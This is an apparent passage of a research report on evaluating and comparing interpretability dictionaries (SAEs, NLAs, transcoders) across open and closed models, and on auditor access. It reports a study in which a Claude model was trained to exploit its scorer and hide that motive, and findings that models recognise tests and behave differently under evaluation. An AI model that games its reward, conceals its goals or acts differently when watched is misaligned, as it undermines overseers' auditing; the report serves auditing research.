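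Tests of usefulness would be a better basis for comparison, but so far the tests run on closed models differ from those run on open ones. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known faults in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) found this motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs trained at the same layer, also on generic data, had latents for individual habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the underlying motive.

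*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies Anthropic's method to the open model Qwen3-8B. One of its tests is whether descriptions reveal the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Like the closed-model test, this one concerns knowledge that a model may not state, but the success rates on the two tests can't be compared.

Anthropic usually trains its NLAs on an early snapshot of a model and then applies them to later ones, which could affect the Claude figures. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that they transfer well but does not study this carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has since found that NLAs explain only slightly less variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of the same model, so this is probably a minor concern.

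### Graphs built from cross-layer transcoders

In 2025, Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, whereas an ordinary transcoder covers a single MLP layer.

Researchers use these latents to draw a graph of how a model arrives at its next token, with influence running from the input tokens through the active latents to the output. Because the transcoder's predictions are imperfect, the graph also includes error nodes, which represent what the latents missed and can't be traced back any further.

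Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

Suppose that in every graph below, 80% of each node's input comes from latents or tokens and 20% from errors.

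| Latents between the input token and the output | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 80% | 51% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% |

Each extra step multiplies the replacement score by 0.8, while completeness stays the same. The replacement score will therefore be lower for a model that takes more steps to reach an answer, or for a harder prompt, even if the transcoder is equally accurate at each step. Completeness is safer for comparing models, although it still depends on the prompt.

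Researchers have since built attribution graphs for open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, sometimes using a separate transcoder for each layer. Graphs built with per-layer transcoders tend to have longer paths, because each latent writes to only one layer and has to influence later layers through other latents. The longer paths would lower their replacement scores whether the model is open or closed.

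Prompts are also hard to match. Anthropic chose many of its prompts to study particular abilities of Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as planning a rhyme before writing the line. A much smaller open model may not plan, so the same prompt could test a different computation. Pruning, which removes latents with little influence to make a graph readable, is easier to match. If the removed latents count as errors, heavier pruning lowers both scores, so researchers would have to prune equally or score the full graphs. Unless the prompts, transcoder types and pruning match, scores from Claude and an open model are weak evidence of which transcoder is better.

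### OpenAI's recipe on GPT-2 small and GPT-4

OpenAI's paper offers the most direct comparison for sparse dictionaries because it trained TopK SAEs on both an open model and a closed one. The amount of training text an SAE needed grew with its width at nearly the same rate on both models, which supports using the open model to plan SAE training on the closed one.

For several tests of the latents, OpenAI gives figures only for GPT-2 small. Where it has results for both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, it calls them "qualitatively similar", which could describe a trend that has the same direction in both models but is half as strong in one. Readers can expect OpenAI's preferred design choices to work on a closed model, but they can't convert a GPT-2 score into a GPT-4 score.

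### How far do large open models narrow the gap?

The comparison with GPT-2 small is weak partly because that model is small and old, but some open SAEs now cover much larger models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire described them as the first public SAEs for any model of that scale. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two Meta models. Goodfire reports that the SAE for the larger model reads layer 50 and has an L0 of 121.

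Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* covers smaller models, the largest of which have 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. The 35-billion one uses only part of its weights for each token. The Qwen Team reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of the suite's SAEs. This is better than OpenAI's 7% and Anthropic's 65%, but the Qwen dictionaries have at most about 128,000 latents, which makes them more than 100 times narrower than OpenAI's.

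L0 and the share of dead latents don't establish how good a dictionary is. Because Llama 3.3 70B is open, anyone with the hardware can get the missing scores. They can run the model on a chosen text, compute the variance explained by Goodfire's SAE and separate out the dominant direction. Goodfire's SAEs for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models could also help test OpenAI's finding that larger models need wider dictionaries, though two models are too few to fit a trend.

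Large open models would also allow a comparison between methods. Llama 3.3 70B has an SAE at layer 50 and an NLA at layer 53. Gemma 3 27B is a better choice because Google's SAEs cover every layer, including layer 41, where Anthropic's NLA works. Someone could score both methods on the same activations to see how NLA scores relate to SAE scores on that model. Anthropic has used both methods on Claude Opus 4.6, but only Anthropic could run this comparison there.

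Hardware is still an obstacle. Most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, so Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* includes databases of the texts that activate each latent most strongly. For these researchers, R1 is only a little more accessible than GPT-4, whose latents anyone can browse in OpenAI's viewer. Checking an NLA is even harder, because the one for Llama 3.3 70B needs a verbalizer of about 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor of 47 billion, in addition to the subject model.

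Access to the training text is another limit. The Qwen Team trained its SAEs on in-house pretraining data, so an outsider can test them but can't retrain them under the same conditions.

Anyone can repeat the Qwen Team's experiment on unwanted language switching, but readers depend on Anthropic's account of its work on a similar fault in Claude. The Qwen Team saw a Qwen3 model mix Chinese into an answer to an English prompt. The team found a highly active latent for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model used it, and Anthropic then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

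Large open models are thus good for testing whether a method still works at scale, which only a few companies could once do. They are less reliable for predicting how a method will score on a particular closed model. Goodfire found R1 qualitatively different from models that aren't trained to reason, and had to work out new ways to steer it. If two open models can differ that much, a score from R1 is a poor estimate of the score for Claude.

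### One dictionary for several models

Researchers have recently tried to train one dictionary for several models at once, so that latent 500, for example, stands for the same concept in all of them. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four open models of about a billion parameters each.

All four models process the same text but split it into tokens differently, so a program first finds stretches that match in all four and takes each model's activation at the end of each stretch. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share one list of latents. The method scales the encoders' outputs so that no model dominates, adds them together, and makes the 128 latents with the highest totals active for all four models. Each decoder then rebuilds its own model's activation from those latents, and is also trained to rebuild it from the other models' latent values.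 Half of the time, the method selects latents using only one model's encoder, so that the dictionary will later work without the other models.

The table compares the shared dictionary, with each model choosing its own latents, with a separate SAE for each model.

| Subject model | Separate SAE | Shared dictionary | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 | 80.7% | 79.4% | 98% |
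| OLMo 2 | 81.2% | 79.5% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 | 86.8% | 82.1% | 95% |

Gemma has the highest variance explained in both columns, but its score drops the most with a shared SAE. Dividing the shared SAE's score by that of a separate SAE partly corrects for some models being easier to reconstruct than others, much as comparing a probe on latents with a probe on raw activations does. However, a badly trained separate SAE would inflate the ratio and make the developer's result look better than it should.

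Ognev and colleagues can also add a model later. They freeze the list of latents and their written descriptions, then train an encoder and a decoder for the new model only. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture from the original four, reached 97% of the score of its own separate SAE. Hunyuan-1.8B, from another company, reached 101%. The new model had to select latents by itself for part of the training. Without that, Qwen3.5-2B fell to 43%.

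Training a shared dictionary requires matched activations from all the original models. Adding another model requires its activations and the latents active for the original models on the same text. Outsiders can't add Claude or GPT-4 because they don't have access to those models' activations. The developers could, because the original models are open and can be run in-house alongside their own, without any activations leaving the company.

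*SharedSAE* doesn't include a closed model, and its method may work less well on a frontier one. All the tests used models of about one or two billion parameters. A frozen dictionary from such models has latents for the concepts they represent, but a much larger model probably represents many others. The dictionary could then reconstruct the larger model's activations badly even if that model's own SAE did well, and the low ratio would reflect the age and size of the original models. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a design that could help, with one decoder for shared concepts and a private decoder for each model's own concepts.

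The shared latents are also less alike than their common numbering suggests. When latents were selected separately for each of the four models on the same piece of text, an average of 59 out of 128 were common to all four. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead translates each model's activations into a common space and trains a single SAE there. For any two models, the number of latents active in both was about 0.6 times the number active in at least one, which is about 24 shared latents out of the 32 active in each model.

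Models that agree on when a latent is active may still use it differently. Ognev and colleagues found that descriptions that fitted a latent well in one model usually fitted it well in the others, with correlations around 0.9. The correlations were only about 0.4 for scores of how far a latent affected the output as its description implied. A shared dictionary is therefore better for comparing what models represent than how they use it. An auditor who knew that a latent for deception changed an open model's behaviour would still have to test whether it did so in the closed model.

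## What would a fair comparison require of developers?

Most quality scores require only the model being scored, so the developer of a closed model can compute them in-house and publish the results without releasing any weights. For outsiders to trust those results, the developer would also have to run the same code on an open-weight model, where outsiders can check its work. Adding a closed model to a shared dictionary also requires matching its activations with those of other models.

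### What each score needs

| Score | What the evaluator needs besides the SAE | Can the developer publish it without releasing weights? | Can outsiders compute it for an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, L0, dead latents | Stored activations | Yes | Yes |
| Delta loss | A way to replace activations mid-run and run the remaining layers | Yes | Yes |
| Automated interpretability | Latent activations with their text, and a judge | Yes | Yes |
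| SAEBench | Labelled data, and a way to change latents and measure the effect | Yes | Yes |
| Compute-equivalent loss | The same as for delta loss, plus a curve of the subject model's loss against training compute | Yes | Only if they have the curve |

Delta loss is the rise in prediction loss caused by using the SAE's reconstruction. Compute-equivalent loss, which OpenAI preferred for GPT-4, expresses that rise as a reduction in training compute. For example, the reconstruction might raise a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.2. If a model of the same design trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.2, using the SAE is equivalent to removing 90% of the training compute. To find that fraction, an evaluator needs the losses of several models of the same design trained with different amounts of compute. The Gemma 3 download doesn't include those losses, so this is the one score that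 outsiders couldn't easily check even on an open model.

Interpretability scores come with example texts, which could be confidential if they came from customers or private training data. The developer can avoid this by using public text. Chanin notes that SAEBench's unlearning test needs a chat model and its other tests use base models, so the developer would also have to state which version of the model it tested.

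### One pipeline on two models

In a calibration run, the developer would use one pipeline to train and score SAEs on both its closed model and a public one. Gemma 3 27B is a good choice for the public model because it already has SAEs to compare with. McDougall and colleagues trained their widest range of SAEs at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, close to the depths developers chose for Claude 3 Sonnet (halfway), Claude Opus 4.6 (about two-thirds) and GPT-4 (five-sixths). Google also provides versions of these SAEs for the chat-tuned Gemma, made by training them further on Gemma's responses to users' prompts. A developer whose closed model is an assistant should use the chat-tuned Gemma too.

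The run would have four steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes its plan, with the layer, widths, L0s, test text and number of training runs.
2. It trains SAEs on both models with the same code and scores them on the same public text.
3. It publishes the code, the SAEs for Gemma and the scores for both models.
4. Outsiders score the published Gemma SAEs again, then retrain at least one from scratch.

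Scoring the SAEs again tests whether the developer measured them correctly, and retraining tests whether the published recipe really produces them.

Suppose the developer reports that its SAEs explain 80% of the variance in Gemma and 70% in its closed model. Outsiders score the same Gemma SAE at 79.8%, and the copies they retrain score between 79.2% and 80.7%. They can conclude that the pipeline works as described, at least on Gemma. The 70% figure becomes more credible because the same code produced it.

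Suppose the developer reports that a sparse autoencoder explains 80% of the variance in Gemma's activations, but outsiders get 75%. They read the code and find that the developer divided the error by the activations' average squared length instead of their variance. If the mean activation accounts for 20% of that average squared length, a 20% error by the developer's method is a 25% error by the usual method (0.20 / 0.80), which explains the whole difference.

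It would be wrong to take five points off the closed model's score as well, because the correction depends on that model's own mean.

| Share of the closed model's average squared length due to the mean | Corrected score (reported as 70%) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 40.0% |

The mistake is visible in the public half of the comparison, but only the developer can correct the closed half, either by scoring it again or by publishing how much of the score is due to the mean. Nobody should use the 70% figure until the developer has done one of these.

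The public half of the comparison can also show whether the developer's training method is weak. If Google's SAE with the same layer, width and L0 explained 86% of the variance under the developer's scoring code, the developer's method would be six points worse on Gemma. Some of the shortfall on the closed model might then come from the method too.

### What a matching public score can't prove

Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer reported all its results on the closed model. It could train ten SAEs on that model and publish only the best. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. Publishing the plan in advance makes this harder to do by accident, but outsiders can't check that the developer followed it.

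A match on Gemma also doesn't show that the two models are equally hard to decompose. The ten-point gap in the example could mean that the recipe is poorly suited to the closed model, or that any SAE of that size would do worse on it. Running the pipeline on more public models would help show how unusual the closed model's score is. If scores on six open models ranged from 68% to 84%, the closed model's 70% would be low but not unusual. If they ranged from 79% to 82%, 70% would be unusual, though the reason would still be unclear.

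An auditor who could choose the text and watch the run on the closed model would solve the reporting problem. Access to activations may also make false reports easier to catch. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained detectors on about 1,050 small classifiers and tested the detectors on other classifiers. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false response above a random honest one.

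Detectors that saw only the classifier's final yes or no scored 0.50, no better than guessing. On average, the raw score behind that answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Goyal and colleagues explain that many layers of activations are harder to fake than one output. However, their classifiers had only five inputs and three hidden layers, so the result may not apply to language models.

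### A minimum report

Even without a calibration run, a developer could publish enough for readers to judge which open-model figures are comparable with its own.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Curves | Variance explained and delta loss for at least three widths and three L0s, including some that open suites use |
| Layer | Its depth as a fraction of the model, and the site within the layer |
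| Normalization | Whether each token has its own scaling, the baseline for the error, the treatment of very long activations, and the first principal component's share of the variance |
| Evaluation text | A public dataset, the passage length, and which tokens the score leaves out |
| Baselines | Interpretability scores for an SAE with random directions, and the accuracy of probes on raw activations |
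| Seeds | The number of training runs, the spread of their scores, and how many other runs the developer left out |
| Dead latents | Their share, the size of the sample, and how often the live latents are active |

The full curves matter because a developer could otherwise publish only its most flattering point. With them, outsiders could compare scores at the same L0, such as 50 or 150, two of Google's targets.

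Activation frequencies belong in the report because developers can control them. McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty that eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that frequently active latents were slightly less interpretable on Gemma 3 1B. Two dictionaries with the same L0 and share of dead latents could therefore differ in how much of their activity comes from less interpretable latents.

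### What outside evaluators can see

Directly checking the closed model's half of the comparison requires access to its full activations, weights and architecture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this white-box access and describes it as highly limited. Many evaluators can only send prompts and read answers through an API, and the developer decides whether to offer more. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could also read the model's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning), but METR's list of what OpenAI provided doesn't mention activations.

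OpenAI has since gone further by announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). Most of this work concerns alignment, monitoring and safety tests, but Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report on Goodfire's announcement, describes access to internal signals from training runs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire is promised.

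Goodfire would be well placed to check a closed dictionary, since it has trained SAEs on Llama and DeepSeek R1 and could run the same tests inside OpenAI. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. As described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the arrangement looks more like contract work than an audit. Goodfire also has business ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose dictionaries an auditor would most want to compare. According to IT之家, OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025.

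Anthropic has named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that the terms of access were still under discussion. None of these arrangements is publicly known to cover dictionary quality.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI suggest how an outside assessor could check a closed model's scores. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. On similar terms, an assessor could rerun the part of a calibration that uses the closed model, then publish a statement that the scores matched and list anything it couldn't check. The activations would stay inside the company.

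Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as a company's own evaluators. It reports that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already lists activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators. If outside evaluators had equal access, a company that used an SAE in its own audit would have to let them use it too, and they could then measure the SAE's quality.

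Apollo's main reason is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. Using its own methods for reading activations, Anthropic found signs of this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the model's written output. An evaluator who saw only the text would have missed most of these cases.

Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit of such access on four open-weight language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. They trained small classifiers to detect when a model had lied as instructed, and varied how much information the classifiers received. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. Classifiers given one hidden layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts, while those given none scored 0.90 even with 3,000.

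An evaluator also needs activations from only one layer to measure an ordinary SAE's variance explained. An auditor who has activations for lie detection could therefore score an SAE at the same layer with little extra access. More API queries can't make up for missing activations, because variance explained is undefined without them.

The lie detectors also show the limits of access. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. Access to more layers made detection worse for one of these other kinds, in which a model gives a different answer under pressure. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information lets a detector fit its training examples too closely.

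### Secrecy, security and cost

Anthropic cited competition among its reasons for withholding details of Claude 3 Sonnet, and that concern has some basis. Reuters reports that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. It also cites a person familiar with past dealings, who said that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have worked out characteristics of closed models through an API alone.

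Some quality figures would reveal a model's size. For example, 300 random directions capture, on average, a fraction of the activations' squared length equal to 300 divided by the model's number of dimensions. A published baseline of 3% would therefore reveal that the model has 10,000 dimensions, so the minimum report includes random baselines only for interpretability. Its other items reveal much less about the model's design, and Anthropic and OpenAI published several of them in 2024. The calibration run also requires training code, but OpenAI has already released its SAE code.

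Security is a good reason not to hand over large sets of activations or the model itself, but the minimum report and the calibration run require neither, since only scores leave the company. An auditor who checks the closed half does need access, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests ways to limit the risk, such as isolated rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. It covers companies' own auditors, whom a company can control more easily than outsiders. Apollo Research believes isolated environments can work for outsiders too, but says someone still has to build them.

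The compute required depends mostly on the number of SAEs. Google's grid for the residual stream has four widths and three L0s, or 12 SAEs per layer. Google trained extra random seeds for only one combination of width and L0. A developer could do the same, and with two extra runs would need 14 SAEs per layer for each model, or 28 in total. The developer may already have many of the SAEs for the closed model. Templeton and colleagues varied both width and training length before they trained their largest SAE, so their extra work would have been mostly scoring and the work on the open model. A developer with less compute could drop the widest SAEs, which take the most compute to train, and calibrate on the rest.

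### Is any current score worth standardising?

A standard could do harm if it rewarded the wrong thing. Chanin argues that researchers improve SAEs through many small comparisons, each building on the previous winner, so a bad score can misdirect all the work that follows. Current benchmarks carry this risk. In Chanin's test of four similar SAEs, a different SAE came first for each random start on several SAEBench scores. If developers had to publish such a score, they would have a reason to optimize for random variation.

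Variance explained is much more stable, but a developer could raise it by widening the dictionary. No current score is good enough to be a target or a pass mark. These flaws are a weaker objection to standardizing the conditions of measurement, because readers need to know the text, baseline and L0 to interpret any score, including a better one. A standard could also start with reconstruction, delta loss and dead latents, then add a benchmark only once it passes tests like Chanin's, such as whether its score rises as an SAE trains and whether repeating it gives nearly the same result.

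Developers should also keep their SAEs and the model snapshots those SAEs were trained on, so that they can re-evaluate them with better metrics later. If Anthropic and OpenAI still have their 2024 SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, they could run SAEBench's more reliable tests on them now and publish the results without releasing either model.
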